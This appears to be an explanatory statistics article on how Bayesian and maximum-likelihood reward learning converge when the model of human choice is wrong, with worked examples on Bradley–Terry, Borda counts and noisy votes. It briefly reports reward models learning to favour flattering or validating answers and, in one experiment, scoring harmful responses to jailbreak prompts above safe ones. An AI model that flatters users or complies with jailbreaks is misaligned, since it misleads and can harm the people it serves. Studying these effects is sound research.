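# Bayesian Reward Learning with a Wrong Model of Human Choice: Convergence and Sensitivity to the Prior

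## Learning a reward from human choices

Reward learning methods infer what people value from their choices. An AI system using them learns a *reward*, a function that scores outcomes or responses by how good they are for the person. Developers use these methods because nobody can write down a reward for open-ended work like answering questions, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one. In Bayesian reward learning, the system starts with a probability for each candidate reward and updates these probabilities as it observes choices. To do this, it needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how likely each choice is, given a reward. Every choice model in use is wrong in some way, so it matters which reward the system settles on under a wrong model and how much that result depends on the starting probabilities.

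### Comparisons, demonstrations and the probability of a choice

Most of the human choices that shape chatbots are pairwise comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons to train simulated robots. Their contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds over each pair. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a backflip. Developers of language models use comparisons to train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores responses, and then train the chatbot to give responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

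People, even experts, choose inconsistently, so a model of their choices has to be probabilistic. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising attorneys to compare legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The document meant to be better had a win rate of about 67%.

The usual choice model for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

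P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

where r is the reward. The formula becomes simpler in log-odds. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen: 0 for an even chance, 1 for a 73% chance, 2 for an 88% chance. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of preferring A to B are just r(A) − r(B). Only differences in reward count, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reward models built on this formula as the most common kind.

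A comparison offers two options, but much human behaviour is a choice among many. When someone demonstrates how to drive round a corner, they pick one path out of all the paths they could have taken. The standard model for such cases is Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(choice c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ the person had, and β measures how reliably the person picks high-reward options. Take three paths with rewards 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1 the person picks the best path 67% of the time, with β = 3 they pick it 95% of the time, and with β = 0 they pick at random. For two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model again. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that the same formula covers corrections to a robot's movement, spoken instructions and switching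 the robot off, once one specifies the options the person was choosing from.

That last condition is easy to get wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

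### Bayes' rule for a reward, with numbers

Bayes' rule turns a choice model into a method of learning:

P(r | choices) = P(choices | r) · P(r) / P(choices)

P(r) is the *prior*, the probability of the reward r before any choices are observed. P(choices | r) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed choices if r were the true reward, and it comes from the choice model. P(r | choices) is the *posterior*, the probability of r given the observed choices. The denominator only makes the posteriors add up to one.

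In a small constructed example, a user has a mistaken belief, and a chatbot can reply in three ways: A corrects the mistake plainly, B adds praise to the correction, and C agrees with the user. The learner considers only two rewards, each with a prior of 0.5. The candid reward scores A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and the soothing reward scores them at 0, 1 and 1. The person then answers three comparisons.

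| Observed choice | Probability under the candid reward | Probability under the soothing reward | Posterior of the candid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.73 |
| C over B | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.59 |
| A over C | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.83 |

In the first row, the candid reward puts A one point above B, so the model gives the choice log-odds of 1, or a probability of 73%. The soothing reward reverses the gap and gives 27%. Multiplying down each column gives the likelihood of all three choices, which is 0.173 under the candid reward and 0.036 under the soothing one. With equal priors, the posterior odds equal the ratio of these likelihoods, about 4.8 to 1, so the candid reward has a posterior probability of 0.83. If its prior had been 0.2, the same three choices would have raised its probability to 0.54.

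Over many comparisons, the posterior favors the reward that predicts best on average, as measured by the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler). This is the average log-probability lost by predicting with one distribution when another generates the data. Suppose the person really picks A over B 60% of the time. The candid reward predicts 73%, for a KL divergence of 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.731) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.269) = 0.04. The soothing reward predicts 27%, for a KL divergence of 0.24. Neither prediction is right, but the candid reward gains an average of 0.2 in log-odds over the soothing one per comparison. After fifty comparisons of A with B, the expected gain is 10, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1.

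### What it means for the choice model to be wrong

A choice model is *misspecified* when no reward makes it reproduce people's actual choice behaviour, or when only a wrong reward does. A reward is judged against the *true reward*, the one the person's values define, whether or not their choices reveal it. Inconsistent choices alone do not make a model misspecified, since the Bradley–Terry model gives some probability to people picking the worse response.

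Two constructed examples illustrate the two halves of the definition. First, suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, so the log-odds are 1 in each case. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds for A over C must then be 2, a probability of 88%. If people choose A over C only 75% of the time, no reward fits all three figures. Second, suppose people's choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly, except that every extra hundred words adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing a response, even though the extra words are useless. A reward that adds 0.5 per hundred words reproduces every choice probability, but it is wrong because it assigns value to useless words.

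Researchers differ on whether the second case counts as misspecification. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call the Bradley–Terry model correctly specified whenever differences in some reward generate the choice probabilities, as they do in the length example. The econometricians Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, call a model misspecified if the data depart from what it implies at the *true* value of the quantity of interest, which makes the model misspecified in the length example. The stricter definition is the useful one for reward learning, because a good fit to the choices is of little use if the reward that produces it is wrong.

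Three everyday causes produce errors of this sort.

**Annotators disagree.** *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators took opposite sides on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Over 75% of the disagreements involved things like the preferred level of detail or an ambiguous prompt, so most of the disagreement reflects taste rather than error. Standard training nevertheless pools the votes and treats them as noisy readings of one shared reward. The annotator's identity is then *hidden context*, meaning information that affects the choice but is not given to the reward model.

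Pooling choices from annotators with different preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when the model holds for each annotator. In a constructed example, half the annotators score A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half score them equally and so choose at random. The pooled group picks A over B 69% of the time, and B over C at the same rate. Under Bradley–Terry, these rates imply that the group would pick A over C 83% of the time, but it does so only 74% of the time.

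**Attention lapses.** Under Bradley–Terry, the chance of picking the worse response approaches zero as the reward gap grows. But a person who sometimes clicks without reading will still make errors at the same rate when the gap is very large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which caps the probability of choosing the better option at 95% however large the gap. An unmodified Bradley–Terry learner would infer a reward difference of 2.9 from that 95% rate, even if the true difference were 10.

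The frequency of lapses is harder to estimate. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68% of them. Bradley–Terry noise alone would give roughly this figure if people had an 80% chance of choosing their favourite each time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, ignoring ties). Stronger evidence of lapses is that agreement reached only 74% on pairs where the person had first called one response "much better". The researchers also discarded 151 of 972 original judgements for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

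**People like long or flattering answers.** The preference for length was documented earlier. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model of votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose between two models' responses. Length was the dominant style factor, and controlling for style moved several models noticeably up or down the ranking. The analysis is observational, though, so the effect of length may partly reflect longer answers being better.

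The evidence that people prefer flattering responses is weaker than its reputation suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how far responses validated the user in three preference datasets. The preferred response was more agreeable more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. This gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured it. The size and direction of this error therefore depend on who is choosing and what they think the task is.

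Some of the bias in reward models may also arise during training, after people have made their choices. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) exaggerated five features of responses, including length, flattery and vagueness. On average, these features correlated at −0.12 with human preferences and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

### Two learners and two priors

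The learner in the worked example took the Bradley–Terry formula as exact and was uncertain only about which of two rewards was the true one. Its starting probabilities form a *prior over rewards*, and sensitivity to the prior here means how much its answer changes when those probabilities change. After three comparisons, lowering the prior from 0.5 to 0.2 moved the answer from 0.83 to 0.54. With more data the effect usually fades, provided the questions distinguish between the candidate rewards. The lower prior divides the odds by four, and at a gain of 0.2 per comparison, about seven more comparisons make up the loss.

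Another learner might admit that its choice model could be wrong. For each pair of responses it would write

observed log-odds = r(A) − r(B) + η

where η (eta) is the error of the choice model on that pair: the effect of length, lapses, pooled tastes and whatever else. This learner needs a prior over rewards and also an *error prior*, its initial probabilities for how far, and in which direction, the choice model is wrong. For this learner the pressing question about sensitivity is how far the answer moves when the error prior changes.

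More data of the same kind does not settle that question. Suppose, in another constructed example, that enough people have compared a long response with a short one to establish that the log-odds are exactly 1 in favour of the long one. A learner that assumes Bradley–Terry is correct infers that the long response is better by exactly 1, whatever its prior, unless the prior ruled that value out. A learner with an error prior has one equation, 1 = difference + η, for two unknowns, the difference in reward and the error η. Let its priors for both be bell curves around 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for the difference. If the error prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, the learner's best estimate of the difference is 0.99. If the error prior has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. More votes on the same pair would change neither estimate,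 because the log-odds are already known.

Andrews and colleagues study this situation in econometrics. They assume that the researcher knows the distribution of the data exactly, so all remaining uncertainty comes from the model's error. They observe that if η is unrestricted, every value of the quantity of interest is compatible with every distribution of data. Their framework carries over quite directly to comparisons, since one of their two running examples is a model of yes-or-no outcomes with equations written in log-odds.

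### Why this applies to reward models without a posterior

Developers fit most deployed reward models by *maximum likelihood*, searching for the single reward that makes the observed choices most probable, rather than computing a posterior over rewards. Jeon and colleagues note that full Bayesian updating over rewards is often intractable. It also requires the developer to choose a prior, as *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) points out for the Bradley–Terry model.

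The Bayesian analysis still describes what such models approach as data accumulates. The logarithm of the posterior is the sum of one term per comparison, one term for the prior, and a constant. With more comparisons, the likelihood terms outweigh the prior term, and the most probable reward approaches the maximum-likelihood one. Under suitable conditions, both approach the reward with the smallest KL divergence from people's real choices, even when the choice model is wrong. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives this result for maximum likelihood in general. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) gives the Bayesian counterpart for a Bradley–Terry learner that infers how much weight a person gives to each of several reward dimensions. There the posterior concentrates on the weights and noise level with the smallest expected log-loss, meaning that it puts nearly all its probability near them.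 These values also minimise the KL divergence, because expected log-loss is the KL divergence plus a quantity that depends only on the people choosing.

A real reward model only approximates this limit, because its data are finite and practitioners commonly train on them only once to avoid overfitting. With enough data, it behaves like the learner that takes its choice model as exact, because standard maximum-likelihood training doesn't account for the chance that the choice model is wrong.

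## Why the posterior converges when the choice model is wrong

With enough comparisons, a learner that assumes its choice model is exact will usually become nearly certain of one reward, even if no reward in its class reproduces people's choices. For two candidate rewards, the proof needs only Bayes' rule and the law of large numbers (the average of many independent draws approaches its expected value).

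### The argument for two rewards

Take two rewards, r₁ and r₂, and divide the posterior of one by the posterior of the other. The denominator P(choices) cancels. The learner treats the comparisons as independent, so each likelihood is a product with one factor per comparison, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [P(r₁ | choices) / P(r₂ | choices)] = log [P(r₁) / P(r₂)] + Σ log [P(cᵢ | r₁) / P(cᵢ | r₂)]

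Here cᵢ is the i-th choice. The prior enters once, while the sum gains a term with every comparison.

Now divide the sum by the number of comparisons, n. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches the expected value of a single term. People's real choice probabilities determine that expectation, whatever the two rewards predict. Write p(c) for the real probability of a choice and insert it into both fractions:

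E log [P(c | r₁) / P(c | r₂)] = E log [p(c) / P(c | r₂)] − E log [p(c) / P(c | r₁)] = D(r₂) − D(r₁)

D(r) is the KL divergence between people's real choices and the choices that r predicts, averaged over comparisons and weighted by the *query distribution*, which is how often people face each comparison. After n comparisons, the log posterior odds of r₁ against r₂ are therefore roughly n · [D(r₂) − D(r₁)]. The odds grow exponentially in favour of the reward with the smaller divergence, even if neither reward is right.

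In the earlier example of the candid and soothing rewards, the divergences differed by an average of 0.2 per comparison. Each vote for A adds 1 to the log-odds of the candid reward and each vote for B subtracts 1, so the early votes can favour the soothing reward by chance. After 50 comparisons, the expected gain is 10 with a standard deviation of 7, and there is a 6% chance that the votes so far favour the soothing reward. After 500 comparisons, the expected gain is 100 with a standard deviation of 22, and that chance is below one in 100,000. The learner ends up certain of the candid reward, even though that reward predicts that 73% of votes go to A and the real figure is 60%.

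### The pseudo-true reward

If the learner considers a finite list of rewards, the same argument applies to every pair on it, and the reward with the smallest D beats all the others. This is the *pseudo-true reward*:

r* = the reward r in the learner's class that minimises D(r)

The posterior converges to the reward whose predicted choices come closest to the real ones on the questions asked. In *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*, Hjort (1990) calls the corresponding parameter "least false". Hjort's results carry over directly because a Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression on the differences between two responses.

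One can find r* by setting the slope of D to zero. For a Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for each response, this gives one equation per response:

Σ w(A, X) · [real P(A over X) − predicted P(A over X)] = 0

The sum runs over all responses X compared with A, and w(A, X) is how often people compare the two. With the pseudo-true reward, the model therefore predicts each response's overall win rate correctly, but its predicted win rates for individual pairs may all be wrong.

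In the earlier example of pooled annotators, the group picked A over B and B over C 69% of the time, and A over C 74% of the time. If all three comparisons are equally common, the pseudo-true reward spaces the responses 0.63 apart and predicts rates of 65%, 65% and 78%. The first two predictions are too low and the third is too high, but A's average win rate is correct at 72%. More votes will not remove the remaining divergence, which is about 0.0035 per comparison.

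Hjort also shows that the minimiser is unique in this kind of model, because the log-likelihood is concave, meaning that it has a single peak. For Bradley–Terry scores, this requires fixing one score, say at zero, because adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. The comparisons must also link all the responses, directly or through a chain. If coding answers are compared only with each other, and poems only with each other, we cannot tell from the data whether the poems rank above or below the code. The general requirement, called *identifiability*, is that different rewards must predict different choices on the questions asked.

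The weights w also matter. Hjort points out that two laboratories studying the same phenomenon with different sampling procedures will estimate different values unless the model is exactly right.

### From two rewards to infinitely many

Berk (1966) proved the first general result for posteriors in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set that Berk called the asymptotic carrier, which consists of the best approximations that the prior allows. This set can contain several points, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges within it, so ties between minimisers can prevent the learner from converging on one of them. In *Consistency a Posteriori*, Berk (1970) gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point.

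The econometrician Halbert White showed the corresponding result for maximum likelihood in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982): the estimate converges to a well-defined limit, the minimiser of the KL divergence. White credits Berk and Peter Huber with raising the question independently, and remarks that Berk mentioned the information-theoretic interpretation only in passing. Hjort notes that for logistic choice, the posterior mean and the maximum-likelihood estimate converge to the same limit whatever the prior density, whether or not the model is correct.

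In an infinite class of rewards, each bad reward fits worse than r* in the long run, but if there are enough of them, some will fit the first few thousand comparisons well by luck. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, address this with two conditions. The prior must put enough probability close to r*, and the class must not be too complex, as measured by how many small regions it takes to cover the part of the class at a given distance from r*. Together the conditions determine how fast the posterior converges. For smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, obtain the usual rate of 1/√n, at which four times as many comparisons halve the typical distance from r*. The prior then only needs a density that is continuous and positive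 around r*. If the prior rules out r*, the posterior converges to the best reward the prior allows.

The law of large numbers in its simplest form also assumes independent data. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) weakens this assumption considerably. It starts by assuming that, for each hypothesis, the average log-likelihood per observation converges. With some further conditions, the posterior density of a hypothesis then shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between its own divergence and the smallest divergence among the hypotheses. The rate of 0.2 in the two-reward example is a special case. However, Shalizi found that when all hypotheses are wrong, conditions on the prior alone do not seem to guarantee convergence, because the prior has to suit the process that generates the data. For maximum likelihood, *A Unified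 Theory of Consistent Estimation for Parametric Models* (Bates and White, 1985) covers data that are heterogeneous and dependent over time.

### The limit may not be the true reward

White warns in the abstract that, although the limit is well defined, the estimate "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest".

In the earlier length example, the posterior concentrates on the wrong reward, the one that values useless words, because that reward fits the choices perfectly and so has zero divergence. White (1994) gives conditions under which the parameters of interest can still be estimated consistently when the model is misspecified. For reward learning, those conditions would have to connect people's choices to their values, and we cannot confirm that connection from the choices alone.

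The choices may also not express values at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often answer without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority's harm classification flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A learner would converge either way, but to different rewards. The result doesn't establish which reward is closer to the truth, and they accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences. Consistency is also not a sufficient test, because one annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive", and both would pass.

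### The width of the posterior is wrong too

With enough data, the posterior of a smooth model looks like a bell curve. This is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, and Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2012 paper extends it to wrong models. The curve centres on the maximum-likelihood estimate, and its covariance, which describes its width in every direction, is

posterior covariance = V⁻¹ / n

V is the curvature of D at r*, or how steeply the divergence rises away from its minimum. Strong curvature makes the posterior narrow.

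How much the estimate would really vary, if one collected n fresh comparisons again and again, is a separate matter. For independent comparisons the answer is the *sandwich covariance*:

sandwich covariance = V⁻¹ S V⁻¹ / n

S is the covariance of the slope of a single comparison's log-likelihood at r*. In a Bradley–Terry model, this slope is the choice (coded 1 or 0) minus the predicted probability of a 1, times the difference between the two responses' features. The formula is called a sandwich because S sits between two copies of V⁻¹ (Geyer, 2003, *The Sandwich Estimator*). If the choice model is right, S equals V and the formula reduces to V⁻¹/n. If the model is wrong, S and V generally differ, and the posterior's width no longer matches the real variation.

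Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a model that assumes measurements have a variance of 1 when the true variance is σ². A 95% posterior interval contains the limit only 67% of the time if σ is 2, and nearly always if σ is ½.

Yes-or-no choices limit this error, because the probability of such a choice determines its variance. In the pooled example, if a different, randomly chosen annotator casts each vote, the sandwich variance of the difference between A and C is only about 5% larger than the posterior variance. Dependence between votes can cause much larger errors.

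Suppose, in another constructed example, that 200 annotators each compare 50 pairs of a long and a short response, and that the long one wins 60% of the 10,000 votes. Annotators differ in how much they like length, so one person's votes resemble each other, with a correlation of 0.2. The variance of one annotator's total is then larger than it would be for independent votes by a factor of

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2 = 10.8

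Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. The posterior variance omits it and is therefore 10.8 times too small, which makes the standard deviation about 3.3 times too small.

| | Votes treated as independent | Allowing for the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 10,000 | 926 |
| Standard deviation of the log-odds | 0.020 | 0.067 |
| 95% interval for the log-odds | 0.37 to 0.45 | 0.27 to 0.54 |

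The narrow interval would contain the value for the whole population only about 45% of the time. More votes from the same people hardly help, because with 200 annotators and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of votes cannot exceed 200 / 0.2 = 1,000. The posterior still keeps narrowing around the pseudo-true reward of those 200 people.

The figure of 0.2 is an assumption. The real correlation probably varies by feature, and is close to zero for qualities that everyone values alike and higher where tastes differ. Votes from different people may be correlated too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that shared working conditions could cause such correlation, which would further reduce the effective number of votes.

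The standard correction adds up each annotator's slopes before computing S, which requires knowing who cast each vote, and that information is often missing. *Whose Gold?* (2026) says that preference datasets with several annotators per item and separate labels for each are scarce, and cites HelpSteer2 as one released without annotator identities. Tempering the posterior, which means raising the likelihood to a power below one, also widens it, but by the same factor in every direction. Any corrected interval is still an interval for the pseudo-true reward and does not account for the distance between that reward and the true one.

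### Which conditions hold in practice

A leaderboard that gives each chatbot one Bradley–Terry score comes close to meeting the conditions. It has few parameters and many votes, the comparisons link all the chatbots, and the log-likelihood has a single peak. It is weakest on stability, because the real choice probabilities and the query distribution can both drift. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), Chatbot Arena's public changes over time, and the platform adjusts how often it shows each model as models come and go. Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, prove a normal limit that does not require identically distributed data, but they assume that the minimiser approaches a fixed value, which may not hold if voters' standards keep rising. Learners that pick their own questions add another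 kind of dependence, since earlier answers affect which comparisons come next.

Making the choice model more realistic can make it unidentifiable. In a correlated probit model, a response's appeal varies from person to person, and the appeal of different responses can vary together. For example, someone who likes one long answer may tend to like others. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that no number of pairwise comparisons can reveal these correlations. They can be learned by asking people to choose the best of three responses.

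Convergence is doubtful for large neural reward models. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same reward, so the minimising weights are not unique and V may not have an inverse. This would be harmless if the reward itself still converged, and the 2006 theorem can in principle cover that case because it concerns predicted distributions rather than weights. But the theorem requires a model class that is not too complex for the amount of data. If every response appears in only one comparison, a flexible enough network can fit each vote ever more closely by raising the winner's score, so the likelihood has no maximum. What the network learns then depends heavily on its architecture and on when training stops.

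Two results from statistics give further reason to doubt convergence. Shalizi recalls work by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showing that in infinite-dimensional problems even very natural priors can prevent convergence to the truth. *Bernstein* (Bochkina, 2022), a review of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem for wrong models, describes simulations in which the posterior approached the best mixture of models instead of concentrating on the best single model. This can happen when mixtures of the learner's models fall outside its model class. Bradley–Terry has this property, since no single reward fits the pooled annotators, a half-and-half mixture of two Bradley–Terry groups. With a small, fixed number of scores, the posterior still converges because the log-likelihood is concave. A large network lacks this guarantee because its log-likelihood is not concave in the weights.

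Even when the conditions hold, the results only describe what happens as the number of votes goes to infinity. Geyer warns that such theorems don't show whether the approximation is good at the actual sample size, and recommends simulation. For a reward model, a developer could generate votes from a known reward with a known bias, compute the pseudo-true reward before training, and check whether networks trained on increasing numbers of these votes get closer to it.

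## Which reward the learner converges to

The pseudo-true reward depends on how the choice model is wrong. When choices depend on something missing from the reward model's inputs, a Bradley–Terry learner ranks responses by how often they win. When people choose more randomly than the model assumes, the learner usually ranks responses correctly but gets the sizes of the reward gaps between them wrong. When the true reward is outside the class of rewards the learner can represent, the learned reward can reverse a preference that people express clearly.

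### Hidden context and the Borda count

Annotators with different tastes are the most familiar source of hidden context. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry learner trained on such annotators' choices ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response is chosen over another response. The theorem assumes that every pair of responses is compared equally often and that the learner can give each response any score, independently of the rest.

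The proof starts from the first-order condition in the previous section, by which the pseudo-true reward predicts each response's overall win rate correctly. With equally common pairs the weights cancel, so for every response A

Borda(A) = average over X of σ(r*(A) − r*(X))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns log-odds into a probability. The average includes A itself, and a tie counts as one half on both sides. Let f(t) be the average over X of σ(t − r*(X)), which is the win rate the model predicts for a response with score t. Every term increases with t, so f does too. Since Borda(A) = f(r*(A)) with the same f for every response, a response with a higher Borda count always has a higher learned reward.

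The argument fails if different responses are compared with different opponents, because f then differs between them. Halpern and colleagues show that the proof does not require all pairs to be equally common. It also works when both responses in a question are drawn independently from the same distribution, and the Borda count then gives common opponents more weight.

Borda counts ignore how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B by 1 unit of reward, 40% prefer B by 10 units, and everyone always picks the response they prefer. A wins 60% of the votes, so the learner puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. But B's average reward is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. The learned reward reproduces the 60/40 split exactly, so comparing it with the votes would not reveal the error.

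Noisy choices would carry a little information about the strength of preferences. If each annotator followed the Bradley–Terry model, those with the weak preference for A would pick it only 73% of the time, and the others would almost never pick it. A would win 44% of the votes, and the learned reward for B would be only 0.25 higher than for A.

A better algorithm cannot solve this in general, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average rewards from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues also report bounds on the loss when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and annotators follow the Boltzmann formula with reliability β. In the worst case, the best response's average reward is at least about β times the Borda winner's when β is large, and this factor grows no faster than β². But any rule that sees only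 one comparison per annotator can lose a factor of about β/2, so much of the loss comes from the data rather than from Bradley–Terry.

The average is also a debatable target. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The learned reward then disfavours information about the grant, even though it matters a great deal to a minority, and the average looks like the better target. But they add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. An average also requires a common unit for different people's rewards, which comparisons do not provide.

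Borda counts can also contradict a majority vote. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) describe five people who rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but red has the highest Borda count because all five people prefer it to green. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these votes, with all pairs equally common, puts red 0.31 above blue. The model predicts that 58% of people choose red over blue, but only 40% do.

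Even cleaning the data can change the result. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority choice for each pair before fitting the model. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. The Copeland rule would put blue first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data. Each alternative had a number between 0 and 1. Alternatives below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone, while those above 0.8 were worth twice their number to half the population and nothing to the other half. The average reward therefore rises with the number across the whole range, but the Borda count drops from about 0.9 to about 0.45 at 0.8. The learned reward closely followed the Borda count.

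Their experiment with real data used a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The test prompts were *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness data and 25% for one trained on both. Pooling the two criteria thus produced a compromise that neither group of annotators had been asked for, although this experiment did not test the Borda ranking itself.

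Even with hidden context, the learned reward can rank responses in the same order as their average rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this happens if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same, reasonably shaped distribution. Momentary misjudgements might meet this condition, but a taste for long answers doesn't, because it shifts the rewards of all long answers together.

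### Wrong noise

Suppose everyone shares the same reward, but 20% of choices are random and the rest follow Bradley–Terry. People then pick the better of two responses with probability 0.8 · σ(gap) + 0.1. If the true gap is 2, they pick the better response 80% of the time, and a learner that assumes all choices follow Bradley–Terry infers a gap of 1.42, the log-odds of that choice. If the true gap is 4, they pick it 89% of the time and the learner infers a gap of 2.05, so doubling the true gap raises the learned gap by less than half.

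Econometricians know this problem as misclassification, since random choices at a rate of 20% have the same effect as recording 10% of choices the wrong way round. *Misclassification of a Dependent Variable in a Discrete Response Setting* shows that such errors make logit and probit coefficients biased even in large samples. (Logit models assume logistic noise, as Bradley–Terry does, and probit models assume normal noise.)

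The learned rewards keep the true order if the theorem's assumptions about pairs and scores hold, because a response with a higher true reward wins more often against every opponent and so has a higher Borda count. If the questions cover the pairs unevenly, the order can be wrong, because random choices shrink one large gap in reward more than two small ones. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have true rewards of 5, 4, 0 and 2, and people compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. The learner puts A 2.14 above C. It puts B 1.42 above D and D 1.42 above C, so B ends up 2.83 above C and ranks higher than A.

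The gaps between learned rewards matter even when their order is right, because training maximises the average reward over the responses a chatbot might give. Take three responses with true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and suppose people compare the first two only with the third. The learned rewards are 2.05, 1.42 and 0. A chatbot that gives the best response 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time has a true average reward of 2.4, which is higher than the 2 it would get by always giving the middle response. But its average learned reward is 1.23, which is lower than the 1.42 for always giving the middle response.

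For rewards built from features, such as length and accuracy, one can ask for something weaker than correct gaps. Perhaps the noise shrinks every feature's weight by the same factor, so that the *direction* of the reward survives and the learner still trades accuracy against length at the right rate. Let b be the vector of true weights, x the difference in features between two responses, and g = b·x the true gap. Let people choose the first response with probability p(g), which is above one half exactly when g is positive. A Bradley–Terry learner then converges to the weights b* that solve

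E[(p(g) − σ(b*·x)) · x] = 0

Try b* = k·b for some number k. The factor in front of x now depends on the question only through g, so we can replace x by its average over all questions with the same g. If that average is proportional to g, all the equations reduce to one:

E[(p(g) − σ(k·g)) · g] = 0

The left side is positive at k = 0, because p(g) − ½ has the same sign as g, and negative for very large k, because σ(k·g) is then more extreme than p(g). Some positive k in between therefore solves the equation. Since the log-likelihood has a single peak, k·b is the pseudo-true value.

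Ruud (1983) gave conditions of this kind in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. Li and Duan (1989) extended the result in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* to any estimate that minimises a suitable convex criterion. According to Chang, Park and Yan (2025), in *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, Ruud had not shown that a positive k exists. This matters because the estimate would show no effects if k were zero, and every sign would be reversed if k were negative. Chang, Park and Yan prove that a positive k exists, and they allow the noise to vary from question to question as long as it depends only on the gap.

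The condition on the average of x is the demanding one, and it depends on the questions rather than the people answering them. It holds if the feature differences follow a normal distribution, or any other elliptical one, but yes-or-no features such as "contains a list" easily violate it. Suppose half the questions vary only accuracy, with a true reward gap of 4, and the other half vary only formatting, with a true reward gap of 2. If 20% of choices are random, the learned weights are 2.05 and 1.42. The learned reward then makes accuracy worth only 1.4 times as much as formatting, although its true worth is twice as much.

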